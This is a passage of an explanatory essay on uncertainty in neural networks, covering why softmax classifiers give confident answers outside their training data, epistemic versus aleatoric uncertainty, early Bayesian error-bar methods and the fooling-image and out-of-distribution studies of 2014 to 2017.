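# Why neural networks give confident answers outside their training data, and why one network cannot show what it does not know

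## What a trained network computes and why it always answers

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and turns it into an output, such as a predicted temperature or a pair of probabilities for "cat" and "dog". Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples with known answers. After training, the weights of an ordinary network stay fixed, so the network is deterministic. The same input always produces the same output, even when that output is a list of probabilities.

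People train networks to use them on new inputs. Usually these inputs resemble the training examples and the outputs are good. When an input resembles nothing in the training data, the network still returns an output in the same format. The field of uncertainty quantification tries to measure how far to trust each prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* why this matters in practice. A model that assigns 95% probability to a wrong class gives false assurance, and people may never question it, whereas a high uncertainty figure lets a human step in before anyone acts.

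### A function fitted at finitely many points

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, defines a model as a function from inputs to predictions. A function, in the mathematical sense, has exactly one output for every possible input. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. In a ReLU network, a very common kind, the rule gives zero if the sum is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. These operations work on any numbers, so no step can fail or return nothing because the input is strange. A classifier for handwritten digits that takes images of 28 by 28 pixels will process any 784 numbers, whether they depict a seven, a shoe or television static.

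Training touches this function in far fewer places. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, write out the standard set-up. The learner has N examples, each an input x_i with its outcome y_i, and a loss ℓ that measures how badly a prediction misses. Training looks for the function h with the smallest average loss on the examples:

(1/N) × [ℓ(h(x_1), y_1) + … + ℓ(h(x_N), y_N)]

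The user wants a small expected loss over all the inputs that may occur, and this average only estimates that loss. The average depends only on the values of h at the training inputs, so two functions that agree there get the same score, even if they differ between those inputs or far from them.

A modern network can fit its training data exactly with a great many different functions. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), a survey by DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, notes that networks in practice usually have many more weights than there are training points, so in general infinitely many weight settings reproduce the data exactly. Something other than the data must therefore determine which function the network ends up computing.

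### Two weights and one training point

A model with two weights is enough to watch this happen. Let the input be a pair of numbers (x1, x2) and the output w1·x1 + w2·x2. The training set consists of a single example, the input (1, 0) with target 1. The squared error on that example is

(w1·1 + w2·0 − 1)² = (w1 − 1)²

and the second weight has dropped out of it.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The slope for w1 is 2(w1 − 1). With a step size of 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap between w1 and 1, so after fifty steps about 1/70,000 of the original gap is left. The slope for w2 is always zero, so w2 never changes.

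Suppose two people train this model, one starting with w2 = 0.3 and the other with w2 = −0.4. Both models finish with w1 = 1 and no error on the training data. For the query (0, 5), one gives 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 and the other gives 5 × (−0.4) = −2.0, so even the signs differ. The data can't be used to choose between these answers, because they contain no example in which x2 differs from zero. If the true relation were x1 + 3·x2, the right answer would be 15.

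How much the two models disagree depends on the query. For (1, 0.1) they give 1.03 and 0.96, a small gap because the query is only slightly off in the untested direction. For (5, 0) both give exactly 5, but only because both are linear. That query is five times as far out as the training point, and the curve x1², which also passes through the training example, gives 25 there.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman name these problems separately. Approximation uncertainty is about which function in the chosen family is best, as with 1.5 against −2.0. Model uncertainty is about whether the family contains a good enough function at all, as with 5 against 25. They consider model uncertainty very difficult to capture, let alone quantify. They think it nearly disappears for a family as flexible as deep networks, because some member will come close to the truth. But approximation uncertainty then tends to be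 high, especially where data are sparse.

A common way to avoid leaving w2 at an arbitrary number is to prefer small weights. Of all the settings that fit the example perfectly, w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 has the smallest sum of squares, and it gives 0 for the query (0, 5). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that gradient descent on a linear model finds this solution if all weights start at zero. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that a small penalty on the size of the weights brings them close to this solution from any starting values. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of squares, w2 in the example shrinks steadily to zero and w1 settles at about 0.990.

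Now everyone who trains the model gets 0 for (0, 5), but there is no more evidence for 0 than there was for 1.5 or −2.0. The 0 comes from the method's preference for small weights. That preference may well be a good one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* argues that smallest-norm solutions have robustness properties that suggest good results on new data, and *Neural Network Approximation* interprets the behaviour of gradient descent as a hidden assumption that the function behind the data is simple. Where that assumption is true, 0 is a decent guess, but the one training example does not show whether it is true in the direction of x2.

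The survey also gives the general form of the example. For any linear model with more weights than data points, gradient descent on the squared error (with suitable step sizes) ends at

final weights = smallest-norm solution + the part of the starting weights that the training loss ignores

In the two-weight case this reads (1, 0) + (0, 0.3) for one person and (1, 0) + (0, −0.4) for the other.

Real networks are not linear, so the result does not carry over to them directly. Changing one weight in a deep network alters the output at many inputs, so training on one photograph does shift the outputs for others. The survey reviews proofs that very wide networks nonetheless behave approximately like the linear case. In the limit of infinite width, a fixed rule called the neural tangent kernel determines how much an error at one input shifts the output at another. The rule depends on the network's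 depth and the type of its units, so the architecture determines how training changes the outputs at inputs without data. For networks of ordinary width this is only a guide, but they can still fit the same data in many ways.

### Why softmax has no value for "no idea"

A classifier might seem better placed than the two-weight model, since it puts a percentage on its answer. The percentage comes from the last step of the computation. The final layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

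p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence.

A network can't signal "no idea" by outputting all zeros, because its probabilities must sum to one. Giving every class a low score doesn't work either. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels, as *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) proves. Logits of 5 and 0 give 99.3% and 0.7%, and so do logits of −95 and −100. Softmax keeps the gaps between the scores but discards their overall level, which might have shown a poor match with every class. Reading the level directly from the logits doesn't solve the problem, because nothing constrains it. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation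 for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) points out that several networks can agree in their softmax outputs while their logit levels vary wildly.

That leaves the equal split, 50% and 50% for two classes, but it already has other uses. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a classifier of cats and dogs that is given a photograph of both animals. The output is 50% and 50%, although the features of both are present and a classifier whose outputs did not have to sum to one might have given 90% to each. A blurred photograph that could be either animal should also get 50% and 50%. If the photograph shows a cactus, the classifier must still divide 100% between cat and dog. Even if it gave an equal split, the user could not tell the cactus from the blurred animal by the output.

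There is no particular reason for the cactus to come out that way. In a linear softmax model, two classes tie only where their scores are equal, and *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows that these points form a flat boundary through the space of inputs. Everywhere else, one of the two classes has the higher probability. The textbook treats similar probabilities as a sign that the model is uncertain between the classes, which is reasonable for inputs like the training data. But the boundaries divide the whole space, including regions with no training examples. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) calls it unwise to seek a full partition of the space from finitely many observations, and attributes overconfident errors on outliers and on samples of new categories to this practice.

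One fix is to add a class for "none of these", but that class needs training examples, and there is no limit to the things that are neither cats nor dogs. Valdenegro-Toro writes that a detector trained on a chosen collection of outside images will likely do very well on that collection and fail on outside images of another sort. He recommends the approach only where the strange inputs are well known in advance. Another fix is to drop the rule that the probabilities sum to one and give each class its own yes-or-no probability. The network can then output 1% cat and 1% dog, but it may not do so for a cactus, since no training example linked cacti to that output.

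The same is true of networks that predict quantities. Valdenegro-Toro describes a design with two outputs, one for the predicted value and one for its variance, which lets a network learn that some measurements are noisier than others. But the variance is also an output of the fitted function, so away from the training data it is extrapolated, just as the predicted value is.

### A prediction, its probabilities and doubt about the model

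A point prediction is the single output that one setting of the weights gives for an input. It can be a number (21 degrees), a label ("rain") or a list of probabilities (50% rain, 50% dry). The list is more informative than the label because it describes how the outcome may vary if the model is right, but it does not show whether the model is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this difference with an example from Kull and Flach. One forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50% and has every reason to trust that figure. Another gives 20% as a best guess, but has so little data that the true chance could easily be something else.

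Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome, and it would remain even if we knew the true relation between input and outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that relation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a coin toss, where even the best model can only give probabilities for heads and tails. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure about this as about the coin, but could resolve the uncertainty by checking a dictionary.

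A single probability can't distinguish randomness from ignorance. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has a completely unknown bias, so that every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that averaging over the possible biases gives a probability of one half for heads in both cases, so the ignorance is, in their words, "averaged out". The two probabilities differ as soon as data arrive. If each coin lands heads ten times in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss is still one half for the fair coin, but Bayes' rule raises it to 11/12 for the other.

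The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when someone can do more than answer immediately. A doctor can order another test, and an engineer can collect more data. More data of the same kind reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, so it helps to know how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. For a forced bet on the next toss, the distinction arguably doesn't matter, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often defend a single probability on this ground.

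The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one models the problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when one measures a single feature but separate when one adds a second. The uncertainty in the overlap counts as aleatoric with one feature. Adding the second removes it but makes the model harder to fit, so it needs more data. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a "modeling convention", and researchers still dispute what epistemic uncertainty is.

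### Measuring disagreement in bits

To put a number on epistemic uncertainty one needs several candidate models. They can come from an ensemble, that is, several networks trained separately on the same task, or from a posterior, a probability distribution over weights that takes the training data into account. The usual yardstick is entropy. For probabilities p_1, …, p_K it is

H(p) = −(p_1·log₂ p_1 + … + p_K·log₂ p_K)

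in bits, where a probability of zero contributes nothing. An even split between two outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0.

A classical identity from information theory then divides the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members represents the aleatoric part, since each member treats one relation as true. Mutual information represents the epistemic part. It is how much we would learn, on average, about which model is right from seeing the true outcome.

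Suppose ten equally weighted models predict the answer to a yes-or-no question. All ten might give "yes" a probability of 50%, or five might give it 0% and the other five 100%. In both cases, the average probability is 50% and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. When all ten give 50%, each model's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the average entropy is also 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. Observing the outcome would give no reason to prefer one model over another. When the models split five against five, each prediction has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is the full 1 bit, and observing the outcome once would rule out half of the models.

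| Probability of "yes" from the ten models | Average | Total uncertainty (bits) | Average entropy of members (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five give 0%, five give 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five give 10%, five give 90% | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All ten give 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| One gives 0%, nine give 100% | 90% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

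Researchers first used the measure to decide which examples to label. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposes requesting labels for the inputs on which the plausible models disagree most. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) applies this idea to choosing galaxies for labelling, and explains that the score is high when each model is certain but their average is uncertain, because the models must then be confidently disagreeing. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the explicit split into aleatoric and epistemic parts, for networks with a distribution over their weights, to Depeweg and colleagues' *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). The split is still in standard use, as in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026). However, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and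 Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues doubt whether the two parts actually measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

For a single network, the averaged prediction in the identity is that network's own prediction, so the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is zero. This is true for both the clear photograph of a cat and the cactus, regardless of how much data there was. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes an agent with only one predictive distribution as one that "pretends to have precise knowledge", which fixes its epistemic uncertainty at 0. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accordingly conclude that a standard network captures aleatoric uncertainty but no epistemic uncertainty. Even a network trained to reproduce the combined output of the ten models perfectly would give 50% whether they all gave 50% or split five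 against five, because its class probabilities contain only the average.

Training several networks is not always enough to detect ignorance about an input. If ten people train the two-weight model with a penalty on large weights, all ten models output 0 for the query (0, 5), so any measure of disagreement is also zero. Measuring disagreement reveals ignorance only to the extent that the models differ on inputs the training data do not cover.

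### Senses of "outside the training data"

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source than the training data. The term covers situations that have little in common, and a method that works in one may be useless in another.

When an input lies outside the region that the training data cover, the network has to extrapolate. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π, whose predictions drift away from the true curve outside that interval. His claim that a model will never make correct predictions very far from its training set is too strong as a general rule, because a linear model of a truly linear relation extrapolates well. But that success depends on the relation staying linear outside the training data, which the data did not test.

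The input may also fall in a thin or empty part of the region the training data covers. A collection of dog photographs may lack certain breeds, or it may contain a hundred dogs and one cat. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw a query point in such a gap and show that a flexible classifier can fit the training examples with its boundary on either side of the point. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls an input "novel" if the probability of drawing it as a training example is approximately zero. That definition includes inputs in an empty gap within the data as well as inputs far outside it, but not inputs that are merely rare.

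An unseen class is a different problem because the network has no output for it. A classifier of cats and dogs cannot label a fox correctly, whatever its weights. Valdenegro-Toro traces this to the closed-set assumption, under which the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist. The fox may look like the dogs in the training set, so its distance from the data may not show that it is new. Ten separately trained networks may all answer "dog" with high confidence, and then the mutual information is close to zero. More photographs of cats and dogs would not add the missing label. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that when new outcomes can appear, even assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible.

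Benchmarks often mix these senses. They label a second set of images "near" or "far" by how much it resembles the training set. Valdenegro-Toro lists pictures of clothing as far from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, though a shirt is also an unseen class for a digit classifier. He calls far inputs very easy to detect, and his own small experiment mostly supports this. He trained a digit network with dropout, which switches off units at random, averaged the results of repeated runs, and used the entropy of the output to tell clothing from digits. The AUROC was 0.97, meaning that a random picture of clothing had higher entropy than a random digit 97% of the time. But some of the clothing had very low entropy, and some malformed digits had high entropy.

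## 1990 to 1995: a distribution over weights instead of one setting

Chemical engineers ran into this problem around 1990, when they tried to diagnose faults in industrial plants with neural networks. They trained a network on sensor readings from normal running and from known faults, and used it to identify the fault behind new readings. But a plant can break down in ways nobody has recorded, so some new readings will be unlike anything in the training data.

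*Fault Detection & Diagnosis Using Neural Network Approaches* (Kramer, 1992) gives a small example with two sensors and three classes (normal running and two faults), each with 30 training examples. Most networks of the time used sigmoid units, which output 1/(1 + exp(−u)), a value between 0 and 1, for a weighted sum u. Kramer's sigmoid network divided the plane of sensor readings with straight lines, often close to the edge of a class's examples. The regions between these lines extend far beyond the examples, so a reading from an unknown fault still falls in one of them.

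This network's three outputs did not have to sum to 1, so Kramer used their sum to check for missing training data. With enough examples in the right proportions and a large enough network, each output approximates the probability of its class, so the sum should be close to 1. A sum well away from 1 therefore indicates too little training data in that region. Kramer notes that the sum can also be close to 1 where data are missing, so the check does not detect every gap. Softmax makes the sum 1 for every input, so the check cannot be used with it.

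Kramer preferred radial units. Each has a centre among the training examples, and its output falls from 1 towards 0 as the input moves away from that centre. If no unit's output exceeds a cutoff such as 0.5, the reading counts as novel.

In *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers* (1992), Barnard and Wessels answered Kramer and Leonard, who had reported the odd behaviour of sigmoid networks in 1990 and 1991. Barnard and Wessels blamed a "mismatch of application and technique" rather than a defect in the networks, which performed satisfactorily in their simulations of suitable tasks. They argued that fault diagnosis requires extrapolation as well as interpolation. This is a fair defence of the networks, but it helps an engineer only if there is a way to tell when a reading is outside the region where interpolation works.

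The same weakness appeared when networks had to learn formulas. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites Haley and Soloway (1992) as an early demonstration that layered networks extrapolate badly even on simple polynomials. In 1993, someone asked on an internet newsgroup how to be sure that a network taught cos x between −π and π would still give cos x outside that range. "You can't," replied Armstrong (1993), who thought the best one could hope for was a constant −1, the value of the cosine at both ends of the interval. Sigmoid units make a constant output likely, since each settles near 0 or 1 for extreme inputs, but nothing guarantees that the constant is −1.

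### Error bars from the weights

In 1990 Denker and LeCun, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories on networks that read handwritten digits, proposed a way to calculate how far the training data determine an output in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*. They reasoned that a training set never contains enough information to fix the weights precisely, so the output can be uncertain even when the data are noise-free. They attributed this uncertainty to a shortage of data, a problem of "quantity, not quality". It is now called epistemic uncertainty.

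Their calculation has two steps. The first finds the range of weights consistent with the data. Near the trained setting, the loss rises in a bowl shape as one changes a weight. If the bowl is steep, even a small change spoils the fit, so the data determine that weight well. If it is flat, many values fit about equally well. The second step finds how much the output for a particular input changes when each weight changes. Together they give the variance of the output:

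variance = g_1²/(β·h_1) + g_2²/(β·h_2) + …

Here g_i is the sensitivity of the output to weight i, h_i is the curvature of the loss along that weight, and β is the overall confidence in the training data. Denker and LeCun admit that β is harder to measure than they would like.

A weight adds a lot to the variance if the data barely constrain it and the output for this input depends on it. The two-weight model from the previous section, w1·x1 + w2·x2 with a loss of (w1 − 1)², illustrates both conditions. The curvature of the loss is 2 for w1 and 0 for w2. For the query (5, 0), the sensitivity to w2 is zero and the error bar is finite. For (0, 5), the sensitivity to w2 is 5, and the formula divides 25 by zero. An infinite error bar is reasonable if every value of w2 is equally plausible. To get a finite one, we have to specify which values are plausible before seeing the data.

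### From prior to prediction

Bayesian inference makes that statement the first step. One chooses a prior p(w), a probability distribution that describes which weights w are plausible before training. The data D then turn it into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) is proportional to p(D | w) × p(w)

Settings that explain the data well gain probability and the others lose it. The prediction for a new input x is the average of the predictions from all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

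p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This Bayesian predictive average replaces the output of the single best setting.

Suppose each weight in the two-weight model has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and measurements have a noise variance of 0.01. After the one example, w1 has a posterior mean of 0.990 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The posterior for w2 is the same as its prior, with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable setting is the same one found earlier by training with a small penalty on the weights, so the best guess for the query (0, 5) is still 0, but it now has a standard deviation of 5. The answers of 1.5 and −2.0, which two people got from different starting weights, are both within one standard deviation of 0.

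Both the guess and its error bar depend on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for w2, the answer would be 0 give or take 0.5, with the same data. The average also covers only functions in the chosen family, which here are linear. The prior gives nonlinear functions zero probability, so the posterior does too. For (5, 0), the average is 4.95 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true relation is x1², the right answer is 25, about forty standard deviations away.

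### MacKay's moderated output

For a classifier the average is harder to compute, because the logit passes through a curved function before it becomes a probability. In 1992 MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier's output should be this average and gave a simple approximation to it. With two classes, the probability of the first is σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), where a is the logit. Suppose that the posterior over weights makes the logit roughly normal, with mean a and variance v. The averaged probability is then close to

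σ(a / √(1 + πv/8))

MacKay called the result a moderated output. With a mean logit of 2 and v = 0, the probability is 0.88, the same as for a single network. With v = 10, the square root is about 2.22, and dividing by it shrinks the logit to 0.90 and lowers the probability to 0.71. With v = 100, the probability is 0.58.

The average probability is lower than the probability at the mean logit because σ flattens out near 1. Suppose that two weight settings are equally probable and give logits of 5 and −1. Their mean is 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, but their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. Raising the logit from 2 to 5 adds only 0.11 to the probability, while lowering it from 2 to −1 subtracts 0.61.

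Nabney's Netlab, a software library from 1996 to 2001, uses MacKay's formula and computes v as

v = g H⁻¹ gᵀ

where g lists the sensitivities of the logit to every weight and H is the full matrix of curvatures. Denker and LeCun's sum keeps only the diagonal of this matrix, whereas the full version also accounts for weights that can compensate for each other. The prior adds some curvature in every direction, which keeps v finite. An input unlike the training data tends to depend on combinations of weights that the training examples barely tested, so only the prior holds those combinations in place and v is large. For networks that predict a quantity, Netlab adds v to a separate noise variance. The first part is epistemic and the second aleatoric.

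In a sigmoid network, this growth has a limit. Far from the data, most units sit near 0 or 1, and small changes to their incoming weights no longer affect the output. The sensitivities level off, and so does v. Moving an already distant input a thousand times further out may therefore leave v and the moderated confidence about the same.

Moderation also leaves the more probable of two classes unchanged, because dividing a logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Moderation helps when someone acts on the probability itself, for instance by sending every case below 0.8 to a human. But a moderated probability of 0.71 is still a single number, so a user also needs v to tell ignorance from noise.

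MacKay's framework also includes a method for choosing the prior. The strength of the penalty on large weights corresponds to the width of the prior, and the method chooses the width that makes the observed data most probable. MacKay lists as an advantage that it can tune many such constants at once, without the noise of repeated tests on held-out data. In the two-weight model with one shared width, the method gives a prior variance of 0.99, close to the 1 assumed above. That figure comes entirely from w1, and it applies to w2 only because the model assumes that both weights come from the same prior.

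### Neal's priors and samples

MacKay's method approximates the posterior by a normal distribution around one trained setting. A normal distribution has a single peak, but the posterior of a neural network has many. Some of these peaks are duplicates, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. Others correspond to different functions that fit the data about equally well, and an approximation around one peak does not capture how their predictions differ.

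In 1992 Neal, in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, showed that one can instead draw sample settings from the posterior itself. The method borrows from the simulation of moving particles. One treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. One gives the ball a random push, follows its path with the help of the loss gradient, and then accepts or rejects the place where it ends up by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. After many rounds, the accepted positions are distributed like the posterior. The prediction is the plain average over S sampled networks:

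p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x, w_1) + … + p(y | x, w_S)]

With enough samples, the averaged prediction comes as close as one likes to the true predictive average. In practice, the sampler may take very long to move from one peak of the distribution to another, so Neal added simulated annealing, which gradually lowers an artificial temperature, to reach a good region sooner.

Neal also studied what a prior over weights implies about functions, which matters for inputs far from the data. Few people have an opinion about an individual weight, but they may well have one about whether the function is smooth. In a network with one hidden layer and independent normal priors on the output weights, the output is a sum of many small random terms. If the priors are scaled to keep the total variance fixed as units are added, the outputs at any finite set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution.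 This kind of distribution over functions is called a Gaussian process. Depending on the type of unit and the prior on the incoming weights, the functions can be smooth or as jagged as the path of a random walk. So two people who both put normal priors on their weights may be making very different assumptions about how the function behaves where they have no data.

This result also removed a common reason for keeping networks small. With suitable priors, Neal got good results from large networks on small data sets, without limiting the number of weights to avoid overfitting.

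### Bishop's test of the input

Bishop took a different approach in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). He left the network unchanged and added a second model to estimate the density of the training inputs, meaning how common they are in each region. A low density at a new input is a reason to distrust the network's output. Bishop tested this method on monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once.

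On average, an error adds to the training loss in proportion to how often such inputs occur. Training therefore does little to prevent even a huge error where the input density is close to zero.

Others built similar systems at about the same time. Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1993) pairs a density model with a classifier trained on simulated hardware faults. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (1994), Roberts and Tarassenko modelled normal medical signals as a growing sum of bell-shaped densities and used this model to find epileptic seizures in a recording. The limit suggested in Kramer's slides contains 95% of normal operation. Setting it requires no examples of faults, but one normal reading in twenty will cause a false alarm.

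A density model can flag an input for which the posterior gives a small standard deviation. In the two-weight model, (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both far from the only training input, so a density model would flag both, but the posterior standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second. If the true relation is linear, the flag on (5, 0) is unnecessary. If the true relation is x1², the flag is right and the posterior's standard deviation is far too small. The density model makes no assumption about how the output depends on the input, so it avoids this error but can't identify which extrapolations are safe.

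### Why large networks arrived without these methods

Neal (2004), in *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*, named two big challenges for the Bayesian approach: specifying the prior and doing the computation. The computation grows much faster than the network because the curvature matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. For 1,000 weights, that is a million entries, or 4 megabytes at four bytes each. For 10 million weights, the matrix takes 400 terabytes to store, and inverting it requires further computation. Denker and LeCun's diagonal version needs little memory or computation even for large networks, but it ignores how a change in one weight can offset a change in another. The normal approximation is also least trustworthy when the model is large compared with the amount of data.

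Sampling avoids the matrix but requires more computation elsewhere. In the standard method, each step of the simulated path needs a gradient over the whole training set, and a prediction from a hundred samples takes a hundred times as much computation as one from a single network. Faster approximations that worked on large networks became a major research topic only in the late 2010s.

Density estimation is difficult for images because, as Denker and LeCun point out, it becomes exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows. Dividing the range of each of Kramer's two sensors into ten parts gives 100 cells to fill with examples. The digit network had about 400 inputs, so the same division would give about 10^400 cells. Denker and LeCun therefore estimated densities over the network's ten outputs instead. But a strange image can produce the same ten outputs as a clear digit, and the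 output density cannot then distinguish the two. Researchers later tried using the features of large networks as a compromise between inputs and outputs.

Researchers probably also had little incentive to accept these drawbacks. They usually ranked classifiers by the share of correct labels on test images from the same source as the training images. In a two-class problem, MacKay's moderation can't change that score.

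## 2014 to 2017: high confidence on meaningless and unfamiliar inputs

Test accuracy does not measure how a classifier treats images unlike those in the test set. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a computer to evolve pictures that a network would label with high confidence. They had hoped for recognisable pictures but got abstract patterns and static, which the networks labelled as digits, animals and household objects, often with confidence above 99%.

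### How to breed a fooling image

They tested two trained networks. LeNet reads handwritten digits and mislabelled 0.94% of the test digits in MNIST. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It learned from 1.3 million images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and its top answer was wrong for 42.6% of the test photographs.

The search starts with random pictures. The computer alters one of them at random and computes the network's confidence in every class. If the altered picture scores higher for some class than any earlier picture, the computer keeps it as the best picture for that class. It then picks another picture and repeats the process. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so the search only explores the function that training has already produced.

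Nguyen and colleagues encoded the pictures in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel is a separate number that starts as random noise. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. People had already used the indirect encoding to breed pictures of recognisable things on a website, so it could have produced such pictures here too.

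Within 50 generations, every run with the direct encoding had produced, for each of the ten digits, an unrecognisable picture that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with directly encoded noise. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, though 45 classes had reached 99%. With the indirect encoding, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. A rule that trusted only high-confidence answers would therefore have accepted many fooling images and rejected many real photographs.

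A third method, gradient ascent, also reached 99.99% confidence. It follows the gradient to change the pixels, instead of the weights, to raise the probability of a chosen class.

Many of the patterns contained some feature of their class. The "starfish" had orange on blue, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A classifier only needs features that separate its classes, and these may be a small part of a starfish's appearance. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the region a classifier assigns to a class can extend far beyond the training examples, as it did in Kramer's network, so a picture deep inside that region can get high confidence. They proposed lowering the confidence when a model of the inputs gives the picture a low probability, much as Bishop had done in 1994. Such models did not yet scale to ImageNet.

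These pictures came from a search for high confidence, so we can't infer from them how a network treats an ordinary unfamiliar image. The weak results with noise on AlexNet suggest that high confidence is far from universal. The experiment does show that regions of false confidence exist and that simple methods can find them.

Some fooling images also fool networks with different weights. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns to fool one ImageNet network, then tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights. The two networks gave the same label to 64% of the patterns, but both gave at least 99% confidence for only 6%, so comparing the networks would have exposed some of the fooling images. However, evolving images against the averaged output of three networks with different architectures still produced at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

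One remedy was to add the fooling images to the training set as a separate class. This cut AlexNet's median confidence on newly bred patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the new class, apparently because it had learned the style of the encoding. The remedy failed for LeNet, whose median confidence on new fooling images was still 99.15% after fifteen rounds of breeding and retraining.

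*SPOOF* (2025) repeats both evolutionary searches on networks newer than AlexNet and LeNet, and still finds high-confidence fooling images. The most susceptible network was ViT-B/16, a transformer, which took far fewer queries to fool than the convolutional networks. Retraining with a fooling class again helped only partly. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) reports a related problem in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. A single unrecognisable image could get high scores for many unrelated descriptions.

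### Confidence on ordinary unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested classifiers on inputs that nobody had optimised. They trained the classifiers on one data set and gave them inputs from another. They then measured how well the largest softmax probability, without any further training, separated the familiar test inputs from the unfamiliar ones.

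Some of their results appear below. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The text classifier labels each word's part of speech.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Other handwritten characters | 0.96 | 86% |
| MNIST digits | Characters in printed typefaces | 0.85 | 92% |
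| MNIST digits | Random noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 0.88 | 77% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Blogs | 0.61 | 93% |

A digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, so its percentages can't be taken literally. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With two classes, a gap of 2.2 between the logits gives the favored class a probability of 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives it 99%.

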